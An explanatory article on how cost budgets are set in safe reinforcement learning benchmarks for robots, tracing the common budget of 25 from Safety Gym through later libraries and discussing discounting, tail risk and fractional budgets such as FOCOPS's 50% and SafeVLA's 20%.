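# How cost budgets are chosen in safe reinforcement learning experiments on robots

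## What is a cost budget, and what does the number mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records unsafe behaviour. The goal is to get as much reward as possible while keeping the total cost under a ceiling, called the cost budget. Papers also call it the cost limit or cost threshold, and write it as d or b.

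Someone has to choose the cost budget before training starts. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a setting that a human selects. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that researchers often pick an arbitrary value without considering how tightly it constrains the task. The choice affects which methods are reported as safe, because "safe" usually means that a method's average cost fell below the budget.

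### One robot and its costs

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. In one task, a small robot moves over a flat floor, using one actuator to turn and another to drive forwards or backwards. It has to reach a green circle. When it does, the circle moves and the robot has to reach it again. The floor also has hazards, which are circles that the robot can drive through but should avoid. The simulator shuffles the layout at the start of every episode, and an episode lasts 1,000 time steps.

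At each step, a neural network called the policy turns sensor readings into an action, which sets how the robot drives and steers. The simulator then gives a reward for progress towards the goal and a cost, which is 1 if the robot is doing something unsafe and 0 if not. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards, and its episode cost is the sum of its costs. For example, a robot that spends 12 steps in one hazard and later 3 steps in another finishes with an episode cost of 15.

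Maximizing reward conflicts with limiting cost in these tasks. Ray and colleagues found that policies trained on reward alone reached high returns by taking unsafe actions. A designer could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe step, but nobody can work out beforehand how safe a given penalty will make the policy. If the penalty is too small, the policy learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the policy may learn nothing at all. By setting a cost budget, the designer can specify the wanted level of safety directly.

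The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It describes the states the robot can be in, the actions open to it, how actions change states, the reward, the cost and the budget. The problem is then:

maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t. E is the expected value, the average over random layouts, the policy's random choices and any noise in the physics. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own budget, but Ray and colleagues combined all unsafe events into one cost and set d = 25 throughout.

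The inequality assumes that all policies with an average cost below d are equally acceptable on safety, so an average of 24 is as good as an average of 2. Ray and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which lowering the cost no longer makes a system usefully safer. If so, d should be set at that point, and Safety Gym leaves it to the system's designer to find it.

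### How training uses the budget

Most of the experiments that use a budget enforce it with some version of the Lagrangian method. The method replaces the constrained problem with a single score,

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected episode cost, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier, a weight that is never negative. Training raises L by changing the policy and lowers it by changing λ, in a loop:

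1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their costs. This gives an estimate of J_C.
2. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a small step size.
3. Score the actions that the policy took. The reward advantage A_r measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation, and the cost advantage A_c measures how much more cost it led to. The combined score is (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ).
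4. Change the policy so that actions with high scores become more likely, and go back to the first step.

SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* gives example code for this loop, with a budget of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001, a step size of 0.035 and an episode cost of 50. SafePO is the algorithm library that Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published with *Safety-Gymnasium*, the successor to Safety Gym. The plain update rule gives λ = 0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876. Dividing the weights on reward and cost by 1 + λ turns them into shares, so reward would count for 53% of the score and cost for 47%. In practice, SafePO passes the update through Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient. Adam's first step is close to 0.035 however large the overshoot, so λ rises only to about 0.036. It keeps rising as long as cost stays above 25. If cost drops to 20, J_C −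 d becomes −5, which pulls λ back down.

The budget d appears only in the second step of this loop. In the expanded score L, the term λd does not depend on the policy, so it does not affect the direction of the policy update. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) drops the term from its policy update for that reason. Two training runs with budgets of 25 and 250 make identical policy updates whenever their data and multipliers match, and early on, with λ near zero, both learn almost as if they had no budget. The budget affects the policy later, as overshoots accumulate in the multiplier. Spoor and colleagues point out that this accumulation can make the multiplier oscillate, with frequent violations of the budget.

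Because the update uses the raw difference J_C − d, the units of cost also affect how fast λ changes. If a simulator assigned a cost of 10 to each unsafe step instead of 1, and the budget rose from 25 to 250, the constraint would be the same, but λ would change ten times as fast under the plain rule. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, guard against this by dividing the overshoot by the largest budget in the task's range. They apply the rule after training, to a policy with fixed weights, and update λ between episodes.

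Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a common alternative to Lagrangian methods, solves a small optimisation problem at every policy update to keep cost within the budget. This means d affects each update directly rather than through a slowly adapting multiplier. Ray and colleagues found that approximation errors kept CPO from fully meeting the budget on nearly all of their tasks, whereas the Lagrangian methods more or less met it.

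### Steps, episodes and discounting

A budget of 25 is meaningful only if we know what the number counts and over what period. In the Safety Gym setting, each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and an episode has 1,000 steps, so d = 25 allows 2.5% of steps to be unsafe. The cost rate is cost divided by steps, here 0.025. Ray and colleagues also compute a cost rate over all of training to measure how much unsafe behaviour learning produced. They concede that this rate can make an unstable run look better than it is, because wild swings between safe and unsafe policies can give the same rate as steady behaviour.

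The 2.5% figure holds only for that combination of cost and episode length. If a walking robot falls and the episode ends after 200 steps, a cost of 25 means that 12.5% of its steps were unsafe. The cost of a step can also exceed 1. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes the navigation cost in Safety-Gymnasium as a sum of separate 0/1 signals, one for each kind of violation. A robot that presses a wrong button while standing in a hazard could then incur a cost of 2 in a single step and reach a budget of 25 in fewer unsafe steps.

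Discounting makes a larger difference. Many reinforcement learning algorithms give later steps less weight, multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If a fraction p of steps is unsafe, spread evenly over the episode, the expected discounted cost is

p × (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

where T is the number of steps. With γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000 the multiplier on p is almost exactly 100. An unsafe rate of 2.5% therefore gives a discounted cost of 2.5, against 25 for the plain sum. Turned round, a discounted budget of 25 permits a quarter of all steps to be unsafe, which is 250 per episode.

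Ma and colleagues reported this conversion. They wanted at most 10% of actions to be unsafe, so they set a limit of 10 on discounted cost; for a plain sum over 1,000 steps, the same requirement would give a limit of 100. *SaFormer* (2023), a method that learns from recorded data, also has different budgets for the two kinds of sum. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, its threshold is 400 with discounting and 4,300 without.

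The factor of ten assumes a constant rate of unsafe steps. If the robot is in a hazard for only its first 25 steps, the discounted cost is 22.2, close to the plain count of 25. If it is in a hazard for only its last 25 steps, the discounted cost is about 0.001. A discounted budget therefore does very little to limit unsafe steps when a robot starts in open space and meets its hazards late.

Several papers define the cost constraint as a discounted sum but measure cost as an undiscounted total over an episode. Ji and colleagues define cost as a discounted sum over an infinite horizon, then report episode costs relative to a limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues also use a discounted definition, and train with limits of 10, 25 and 400. The limit of 400, which they use on speed-limited running tasks, must apply to the undiscounted total, because with 0/1 costs and γ = 0.99 a discounted sum can never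 exceed 100 and so would always satisfy the constraint. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, use a discounted definition too, but warn that many tasks set the threshold as an undiscounted episode sum and that the limit and cost must be on the same scale. Ray and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the cost constraint without a discount. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also leaves the cost undiscounted, although it discounts the reward.

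The mismatch is often harmless. SafePO updates its multiplier from the total cost of each episode, so its budget is in effect undiscounted, whatever the formal definition. The discount factor then affects only the advantages, which means it sets how far into the future costs count when training evaluates an action. The mismatch causes trouble when an algorithm compares d with the output of a critic, a network that predicts discounted future cost. Lim and Yoo test an algorithm of this kind and convert the limit to the critic's scale before comparing. If the limit were left at 25, the trained robot could be unsafe in one step out of four.

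*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs a threshold for each step instead of a total. The paper converts Safety-Gymnasium's budget d with the formula d(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, which is correct if the budget is discounted. At γ = 0.99, the formula turns a budget of 25 into 0.25 per step. If the 25 is an undiscounted total over a 1,000-step episode, the per-step threshold should be 0.025.

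### What the average leaves out

The constraint applies to the average cost over episodes. Suppose one policy spends exactly 25 steps in hazards in every episode, while another avoids them for 39 episodes and spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth inside one. Both have an average cost of 25, so both satisfy d = 25. The Lagrangian update is also the same for both, because it depends only on the difference between the mean and the budget, as Tetteh and Fleming note. Which policy is worse depends on what the hazard represents. If it is rough ground that wears the tyres, the two are about equal, but if long exposure destroys the robot, the second policy loses one robot every forty episodes.

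Testing may not reveal the difference. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that measuring an expected cost would take infinitely many episodes, so experiments estimate it from a finite number. Ten test episodes of the second policy would give a measured cost of zero about 78% of the time.

A policy that meets its cost budget on average can still exceed it in many episodes, even when episode costs are spread evenly around the average. Ma and colleagues tested policies on a Safety Gym task in which a wheeled robot drives to goals, with a limit of 10% unsafe actions. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard Lagrangian method, met the limit on average, at 9.8%, but exceeded it in 47 of 100 test episodes. Training pushes the average up towards the limit because unsafe shortcuts earn reward. If episodes scatter evenly around that average, about half of them should exceed the limit.

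Tetteh and Fleming looked for cases where cost was spread more unevenly across episodes. They ran trained policies from five algorithms on three navigation tasks, for 100 test episodes per training run, and averaged the ten episodes with the highest cost in each run. With CPO on the basic goal task, the mean cost was 19, within the budget of 25, but those ten episodes averaged 139. This is narrow evidence, because it was the only one of nine combinations of algorithm and task whose mean met the budget, and the policy had barely learned the task. Its return was 2.9, while three of the other algorithms reached about 25. Some researchers constrain the worst episodes directly instead of the mean.

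The average also covers different starting situations. Ma and colleagues give the example of a car braking for an obstacle. A crash is unavoidable from some combinations of speed and distance, while the car can always stop from others. An average over all of them does not show which starts are safe under the trained policy, so a policy can meet its budget and still fail every time from one kind of start.

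### The budget and the speed limit

Many robot tasks also have a limit inside the cost function, which readers easily mistake for the budget. In the running tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, the cost is 1 on every step in which the robot moves faster than a set speed, and 0 otherwise. The budget is the average number of these steps allowed per episode. Tetteh and Fleming use a budget of d = 25 for these tasks, as they do for navigation, so a robot may break the speed limit on an average of 2.5% of the steps in a full-length episode.

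Raising the cost budget d has a different effect from raising the speed limit. If the speed limit is 2 metres per second and each step above it adds 1 to the cost, a robot that runs at 2.1 for 25 steps has a cost of 25, and so does a robot that runs at 4 for 25 steps. Raising the budget from 25 to 50 lets either robot speed for twice as long. Raising the speed limit to 2.2 reduces the first robot's cost to zero and leaves the second robot's unchanged. A 0/1 cost doesn't measure how far a robot exceeded the limit, so no choice of d can separate small violations from large ones.

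Kwon and colleagues vary the speed limit and the cost budget separately. The speed limit differs between their running tasks, and the policy never observes it, so it has to infer the limit from the costs it incurs. The policy does receive the remaining budget as an input at every step.

A "speed limit" sometimes works like a budget on average speed rather than a limit inside the cost function. For example, Ma and colleagues train running robots with a speed limit of 1.5 and compare each robot's average speed with that limit. Their own method meets it on HalfCheetah with an average of 1.46, but a robot with that average can still exceed 1.5 on many individual steps.

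Milosevic and colleagues question whether physical limits of this kind should have a budget at all. They train simulated humanoids to walk, with limits on quantities such as joint torque and the force of the foot on the ground, which they cap at 1.3 times body weight. They argue that exceeding one of these limits shows that the gait is deteriorating, not that the robot has used part of an allowance. They reserve cumulative budgets for quantities such as fuel or total exposure, where the harm adds up. Either description could fit Safety Gym's hazards, which are circles on a floor with no physical effect on the robot. Spending 25 steps inside them could represent a tolerable dose of something or 25 accidents.

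## Where does the common budget of 25 come from?

The budget of 25 comes from the experiments that Ray and colleagues ran when they introduced Safety Gym in 2019. They used it in every constrained training run and gave no reason for it. Later benchmarks and code libraries kept the number, usually without comment.

### The original experiments

Safety Gym's tasks have no built-in cost budget, because Ray and colleagues leave that choice to the system's designer. They had to pick a value to compare algorithms, and they list d = 25 for all constrained cases in a paragraph of training settings. They write that they tuned the settings of each class of algorithm by hand to get reasonable performance, but they do not mention trying other budgets.

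The budget of 25 applied to 18 tasks, which combine three robots, three jobs and two levels. The robots are Point, the small robot described earlier; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. The jobs are reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box, and level 2 of each has more unsafe elements than level 1. Besides hazards, the unsafe elements include fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each step of unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost whatever the robot touches, so 25 steps of bumping into a moving object count the same as 25 steps inside a circle on the floor.

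To see how demanding the budget was, we can compare it with the cost of a policy that ignores safety. Ray and colleagues trained such policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and used their final results as reference values for scoring. zifanwu's *CAL* (2024), the code for a later paper on safe reinforcement learning, includes a copy of Safety Gym's files with these values. The average episode costs, rounded, are:

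| Task | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, level 1 | 53 | 54 | 74 |
| Goal, level 2 | 197 | 193 | 193 |
| Button, level 1 | 148 | 264 | 298 |
| Button, level 2 | 163 | 284 | 312 |
| Push, level 1 | 48 | 62 | 30 |
| Push, level 2 | 72 | 141 | 89 |

PPO's cost was above 25 on all 18 tasks, so none of the policies it found met the budget. To meet it, a policy needs to cut PPO's cost by only a sixth when Doggo pushes a box at level 1, but by 92% when Doggo presses buttons at level 2.

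Ray and colleagues' scoring formula suggests one possible reason for a number in this range. They measure how far a policy exceeds its budget with

normalised violation = max(0, J_C − d) / max(10⁻⁶, J_PPO − d)

where J_C is the policy's average episode cost and J_PPO is PPO's cost on the same task. A score of 0 means that the policy met the budget, and a score of 1 means that it went as far over as PPO did. The formula gives sensible scores only if PPO's cost is above d. With d = 50, two of the push tasks would have a denominator of 10⁻⁶, and a policy that exceeded the budget by 1 would score a million. For the formula to work on all 18 tasks, d had to be below 30, and 25 is a round number that qualifies. This is a guess, since Ray and colleagues do not offer it as an explanation, and it does not account for their choosing 25 over 10 or 20.

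The formula also makes the average violation depend heavily on a few tasks. For Doggo, exceeding the budget by 5 gives a score of about 1 on the level 1 push task, where PPO's cost is just above the budget, but 0.017 on the level 2 button task.

Under this budget, safe policies lost most of their return. Averaged over the 18 tasks, PPO-Lagrangian achieved 24% of PPO's return. TRPO-Lagrangian, which applies the same kind of multiplier to a different policy update, achieved 33%. CPO achieved 78%, but only by exceeding the budget, with an average violation of 0.59. PPO-Lagrangian achieved 35% of PPO's return on the level 1 tasks and 13% on the denser level 2 tasks. It achieved 35% with Point, 37% with Car, and 0% after rounding with Doggo.

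Without safety constraints, PPO taught Doggo, a four-legged robot, to walk, but Ray and colleagues report that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe walking at all. Because they trained with only one budget, their results cannot show whether 25 was too strict or the algorithms were too weak. OpenAI conceded in its *Safety Gym* announcement that the hardest tasks might be too challenging for the techniques of the time.

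### How the setting became a default

The budget of 25 first became a default in the scoring code. In zifanwu's copy, the function that computes normalised scores uses 25 unless the user enters another budget. OpenAI recommended in the project's README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Safety Gym* page, that algorithms be compared by these scores. The README also lists the project as archived, with no updates expected, so OpenAI is unlikely to revise the budget.

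Ji and colleagues then used the same number in Safety-Gymnasium, setting the cost limit to 25 for every algorithm. Their experiments cover 54 tasks, including some that Safety Gym did not have, such as running under a speed limit and controlling one body with several policies at once. Their appendix is meant to give the settings and the reasons for them. It explains the starting value and step size of the Lagrange multiplier, and the three settings of a variant that adjusts the multiplier with a PID controller (a standard feedback method from engineering), but it does not explain the cost limit.

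The documentation for SafePO, the accompanying algorithm library, also gives no source or reason for the budget in its example code, though it attributes the length of training (10 million steps, or 100 million for Doggo) to Safety Gym. Ji and colleagues most likely chose the budget for continuity with Safety Gym too. They had a practical reason to do so, because they checked their versions of the algorithms against older code, including OpenAI's, and such a check works only if both versions train with the same budget.

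A second library, OmniSafe, has the same default. Its *On-Policy Algorithms* page reports results for 16 safe algorithms on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all with a limit of 25. The script for reproducing these results lists the algorithms, tasks and random seeds but no cost limit, so anyone who runs it unchanged gets the library's default, perhaps without noticing that the limit is a choice. OmniSafe's *Case Study* classifies algorithms as "radical" or "conservative" and compares how often their costs stay below a preset limit, but it doesn't give the limit's value or the reason for it.

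Ji and several co-authors wrote both Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe, so these libraries did not arrive at 25 independently. One group of researchers is behind much of the number's spread. Others, including Tetteh and Fleming, have since adopted it.

Safety-Gymnasium kept Safety Gym's budget of 25 but changed how cost is measured. A step in Safety Gym's tasks costs at most 1, whereas Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks add up the costs of different kinds of violation. Ji and colleagues also adjusted the Point and Car robots to reduce their wobbling. When Car pushes a box, PPO's cost in Safety Gym was 62 at level 1 and 141 at level 2, compared with 181 and 47 in Safety-Gymnasium. The budget was therefore 40% of PPO's cost at level 1 and 18% at level 2 in Safety Gym, but is 14% and 53% in Safety-Gymnasium. As a result, it looks stricter at level 2 in Safety Gym and at level 1 in Safety-Gymnasium.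 Some of this change may come from differences in how the researchers ran PPO, or from noise, since Ji and colleagues' figures come from only ten evaluation runs.

Even within OmniSafe, a budget of 25 can mean two different things. For Lagrangian methods, it limits the average cost per episode. OmniSafe also includes methods that end an episode once its cost reaches the budget, which is stricter because it caps every episode. On Car's button tasks, these methods have a cost of exactly 25.00 with no spread, because every episode stops there.

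The PPO-Lagrangian agent in FSRL, another library of safe algorithms, has a default limit of 10 rather than 25. A researcher who switches from OmniSafe to FSRL without changing the setting cuts the budget by 60%. zifanwu also uses 10 for five Safety Gym tasks, in a repository whose scoring function defaults to 25. That repository modifies the simulator to speed up training, so its 10 may not be directly comparable with Safety Gym's 25.

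| Benchmark or code | Episode length | Cost per step | Budget | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | 1,000 steps | 0 or 1 | None in the tasks, 25 in the experiments | None |
| Safety-Gymnasium and SafePO | 1,000 steps on running tasks | 0 or 1 for each kind of violation, added up | 25 | None |
| OmniSafe | As in Safety-Gymnasium | As in Safety-Gymnasium | 25 | None |
| FSRL | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | 10 by default | None in the code |
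| CAL | Up to 1,000 steps by default | 0 or 1 by default | 10 on five Safety Gym tasks | None in the code |

### The case for a shared budget

An arbitrary budget can still be useful if everyone uses it, because it makes experiments easier to compare and reproduce. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* collected tasks from several earlier papers into one code base for the same reason.

A common budget makes it easier to compare implementations of the same algorithm. Ji and colleagues ran CPO on Car's level 1 button task with a budget of 25, using both their own implementation and OpenAI's older one. The average cost was about 44 with theirs and 91 with OpenAI's. Since the budget was the same, it cannot explain the gap, which points to differences between the implementations. If each group had picked its own budget, readers could not have told whether the budget or the code caused the gap.

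A shared budget also stops researchers from picking one that flatters their own method. Ray and colleagues rank every policy that misses the budget below every policy that meets it, so a small change in d can reorder a table of results. These are four of Ji and colleagues' results for the Point robot on the level 1 goal task:

| Algorithm | Return | Cost | Meets a budget of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
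| CPO | 20.5 | 27.4 | No |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.0 | 22.9 | Yes |
| PCPO | 18.8 | 20.5 | Yes |
| CUP | 12.0 | 18.2 | Yes |

PCPO and CUP are two more safe algorithms. With a budget of 25, TRPO-Lagrangian comes first and CPO comes last, behind CUP, which earned little more than half of CPO's return. If CPO's inventors could raise the budget to 30 after seeing these results, CPO would come first. Choosing a new budget before training would be less blatant, and its effect would be harder to predict because the other algorithms would also adapt to the looser budget. But a researcher could still gain an unfair advantage by trying several budgets and publishing only the most favorable one. Using a budget that everyone agreed on years ago prevents this.

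A sharp cutoff can separate algorithms whose results differ only by noise. OmniSafe's results for the same task give CPO an average cost of 28.8 with a standard deviation of 7.8, and TRPO-Lagrangian 23.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The two algorithms are on opposite sides of 25, but the gap between them is smaller than either standard deviation. Marking each result as a pass or a fail ignores this noise, whereas Ray and colleagues, when they compare averages over many tasks, accept a violation that is "within noise of zero".

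Testing more budgets also takes more computation. With one budget, Ray and colleagues' design required 162 constrained training runs to test three algorithms on 18 tasks with three random seeds each. Three budgets would have required 486. They already considered the full set of tasks too demanding for many research groups and recommended a subset of six for those with limited computing power. DSRL, a benchmark for methods that learn from recorded data, does test several budgets on each task, but the extra budgets do not require running new episodes in a simulator.

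Results obtained with a budget of 25 can still be useful to a reader who disagrees with that number. Ray and colleagues' cost rate counts all costs during training, including those within the budget, because they reason that equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk. The formula for the cost rate does not include the budget, d, so a reader can use it to compare two algorithms without accepting 25 as the right limit. The results still depend partly on the budget, because the algorithms were trained to meet it.

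### One number, different strictness

The main objection to a shared budget is that 25 is strict on some tasks and lenient on others. Safety-Gymnasium's running tasks widened this gap. A simulated humanoid trained by PPO without constraints breaks the speed limit on nearly every step, for an average cost of 960, so the budget is 2.6% of its unconstrained cost. On Doggo's level 1 push task, PPO's cost in Safety-Gymnasium is 33, so the budget is 76% of it.

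The budget's share of the unconstrained cost is a poor guide to how much return a safe policy has to give up. By that measure, the humanoid has by far the harder task, yet PPO-Lagrangian kept 72% of PPO's return with the humanoid, at a cost of 19, and only 9% on Doggo's push task, at a cost of zero.

This is because a robot on a running task can avoid the cost entirely by staying just below the speed limit for the whole episode. Going faster for a few steps gains it very little, since doubling its speed for 25 steps out of 1,000 would add 2.5% to the distance it covers. Ji and colleagues' results for HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, fit this explanation. Of the eight safe algorithms, the one with the highest return had a cost of 1.1, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 25.2 and earned less. On tasks like this, the speed limit determines most of what a safe policy can earn, so the exact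 budget should matter little.

On navigation tasks, the robot has to find its way between obstacles whose layout changes every episode. Driving through a hazard can be a shortcut, so the size of the budget has more effect on which routes are worth taking. Learning to steer around hazards is also harder than learning to slow down, and many algorithms fail at it. On Doggo's level 2 goal task, PPO earned a return of 42, while the eight safe algorithms each earned at most 0.3, with costs of at most 3.4. All eight would count as successes if judged only on whether they met the budget, even though none of them learned to do the task.

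Those robots also used almost none of the budget, which, together with their near-zero return, suggests that training led them to do almost nothing. If 25 had been slightly too tight, we would expect policies with costs close to 25 and modest returns. A larger budget might have helped by letting the robots explore more before the multiplier grew, but we can't tell from these results.

Averaging over tasks hides these differences. Ray and colleagues' figure of 24% for PPO-Lagrangian combines tasks where the budget was close to PPO's cost with tasks where it was less than a tenth of that cost. It also combines results for robots that learned to drive with results for robots that never learned to walk safely. A different mix of tasks would give a different average at the same budget. To compare code libraries, Ji and colleagues divide an algorithm's average return, as a share of PPO's, by its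 average cost, as a share of the limit. Changing 25 to another number in this calculation would rescale every score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. But the ratio rewards a policy for lowering its cost from 24 to 2, even though both costs are within the budget.

A shared budget becomes less meaningful as a benchmark includes more kinds of danger. *GUARD* (2024), another benchmark for simulated robots, lets users combine eight kinds of safety constraint with seven kinds of movement task. Twenty-five steps of violation could do very different amounts of harm depending on the constraint.

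How much this matters depends on what the budget is for. To compare two algorithms on one task, researchers need a budget that both were trained with, and 25 is useful because many published results already use it. To claim that a robot is safe enough, they would need a reason to think that 25 unsafe steps are tolerable, and neither Ray and colleagues nor the developers who adopted their number have given one. To make a budget equally strict across tasks, they would need a different number for each task. They could set each budget to the same fraction of the unconstrained policy's cost, but the humanoid and Doggo results suggest that this would not make the tasks equally hard.

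## How are budgets set from the cost of an unconstrained policy?

Instead of sharing one number across tasks, researchers can let each task supply its own. They train a policy on reward alone, record its cost, and set the budget to a fraction of that cost:

d = f × J_ref

The budget is f × J_ref, where J_ref is the average cost of the unconstrained baseline and f is a fraction between 0 and 1. If the baseline has a cost of 200 per episode and f is 0.5, the budget is 100. On a task where the baseline has a cost of 40, the same fraction gives a budget of 20.

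Setting a budget this way requires three choices: which unconstrained policy to use as the baseline, when in training to measure its cost, and what fraction of that cost to use as the budget. A 2020 paper on running robots used 50%, and a 2025 paper on household robots used 20%.

### Half the speed of an unconstrained runner

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) introduced an algorithm called FOCOPS in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*. At each update, it computes the best policy within the budget, then adjusts the neural network to match that policy as closely as possible. They tested it on six simulated robots that learn to run, hop or swim. For each robot, they trained PPO without constraints for a million samples and set the budget to 50% of the resulting speed.

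The cost at each step in these tasks is the robot's speed, so a robot moving at 2 metres per second has a cost of 2. Unlike in Safety-Gymnasium's running tasks, no particular speed counts as unsafe, so the budget limits the robot's average speed.

FOCOPS discounts costs with γ = 0.99, so dividing each budget by 100 gives the average speed it allows over a full episode of 1,000 steps:

| Robot | Budget | Average speed allowed (m/s) | Cost with FOCOPS | Return with FOCOPS |
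|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 1.03 | 102.75 | 1,830 |
| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 1.52 | 152.36 | 1,612 |
| Hopper | 82.75 | 0.83 | 81.84 | 1,953 |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 0.20 | 18.63 | 4,530 |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 0.25 | 25.29 | 32 |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 0.82 | 81.27 | 2,486 |

The conversion assumes the robot stays up for the whole episode. If it falls early, it stops accumulating cost, so it could have moved faster within the same budget. HalfCheetah cannot end an episode early by falling, and its numbers fit the conversion. Its reward is mostly forward speed, so a return of 1,612 over 1,000 steps means it ran at about 1.6 metres per second.

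Budgets set this way affected what the robots learned. Zhang, Vuong and Ross compared FOCOPS with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on six robots. In 22 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and robot, the final cost was within 9% of the budget. The algorithms therefore ran each robot at nearly the same average speed, so differences in return mostly reflect how well the robot moved at that speed. With Walker2d, for example, CPO reached a return of 1,040 at a cost of 78, and FOCOPS reached 2,486 at a cost of 81.

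In the reviews NeurIPS published with *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (FOCOPS, 2020), the second reviewer pointed out that each task had only one budget and asked "how and why was 50% chosen?" The reviewer also asked whether FOCOPS would still beat the other methods at other budgets.

The published paper gives no reason for choosing 50%. In an appendix, Zhang, Vuong and Ross train FOCOPS with budgets of 25%, 50% and 75% of PPO's cost and report that it learned to satisfy all three. They did not run the other algorithms at 25% and 75%, so the appendix shows that FOCOPS can work with several budgets but not that it outperforms the other methods at each of them. The reviewer kept a score of 7 after reading their reply and recommended acceptance. Three of the four reviewers had also asked for the budgets to appear in the results tables, and the published tables include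 them.

The first reviewer raised a different problem, which was that speed is part of both the reward and the cost. This puts the two in direct conflict, and the reviewer was unclear what else the robot was optimising. For HalfCheetah, the budget therefore nearly determines the return. A robot limited to an average of 1.52 metres per second can earn only about 1,500 over 1,000 steps, whatever algorithm it uses. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 1,622, slightly more than FOCOPS, by exceeding the budget by almost 9%.

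### Half of what?

The 50% figure depends on how long the researchers train the baseline. The FOCOPS budget for HalfCheetah is 1.52 metres per second, half of the roughly 3 metres per second that PPO reached after a million samples. Ji and colleagues also trained PPO on HalfCheetah, and SafePO's usual training run is ten times as long. Their robot earned a return of 7,014, which corresponds to about 7 metres per second. The FOCOPS budget is about 22% of that speed. The two teams used different code, which may explain some of the gap, but a longer run would probably have given FOCOPS a faster baseline and a looser budget.

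A weak baseline can also make a budget stricter. The humanoid's budget of 20 is a fifth of Ant's. Humanoids are hard to train, and one that still fell over after a million samples would have accumulated little cost before each episode ended. If that happened, the low budget reflects PPO's slow progress much more than how fast a humanoid can safely walk.

The starting policy also matters, because the theory behind FOCOPS assumes that training starts from a policy within the budget. An untrained robot barely moves, so it is usually within a budget of half the trained speed. Among the six runners, only Swimmer had an untrained policy over the budget, and FOCOPS brought the cost down during training by raising its multiplier.

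Zhang, Vuong and Ross set some budgets as a fraction of an unconstrained policy's cost, but they used a fixed budget of 50 when they trained Ant and Humanoid to run around a circle while staying inside a narrower strip. Each step outside the strip had a cost of 1. They give no reason for choosing 50, and they plotted an unconstrained PPO policy on these tasks only for comparison. The discount factor was 0.995, so if the budget applies to discounted cost, as in their pseudocode, 50 allows the robot to spend about a quarter of its steps outside the strip.

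### SafeVLA's 20%

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) set its budget from the cost of an unconstrained vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. The paper describes its method as the first to build safety constraints into a VLA policy, so there was no earlier VLA budget to copy. The two closest methods it discusses, FLaRe and GRAPE, use reinforcement learning to improve a VLA policy's task performance. FLaRe has no safety constraint, and therefore no budget.

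SafeVLA trains a simulated household robot that sees through two cameras and chooses among 20 actions, such as moving its base by 20 centimetres or rotating its gripper. The robot has three tasks, with at most 600 steps per episode. In ObjNav it searches the rooms of a house for an object, in PickUp it picks up an object it can already see, and in Fetch it does both.

In the first version of the paper, a step adds 1 to the cost if the robot hits something that could damage its hardware. It also adds 1 if an object moves or rotates by more than a limit set in the cost function, and 2 if several objects do. Since cost accumulates at every step, a robot that pushes against a wall for eight steps has a cost of 8, the same as one that has eight separate collisions.

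The final version describes the unsafe events in more detail, including touching dangerous equipment such as a gas canister, disturbing a cluster of fragile items, and knocking down a barely balanced object. To find barely balanced objects, the software gives each object a push of about 0.2 newtons and checks whether it moves. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they weight all violations equally, however severe.

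FLaRe is the unconstrained baseline. Like SafeVLA, it starts from a model trained to imitate expert demonstrations, but it then learns from task success alone. Zhang and colleagues train FLaRe until its cost levels off, then set SafeVLA's budget to 20% of that cost.

The first version starts from a stricter requirement, that no episode should have any cost at all. Zhang and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning cannot solve this problem directly, so they constrain the average cost instead and introduce the budget b. Their formula for the new constraint is

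E[c₀ + c₁ + …] + b ≤ 0

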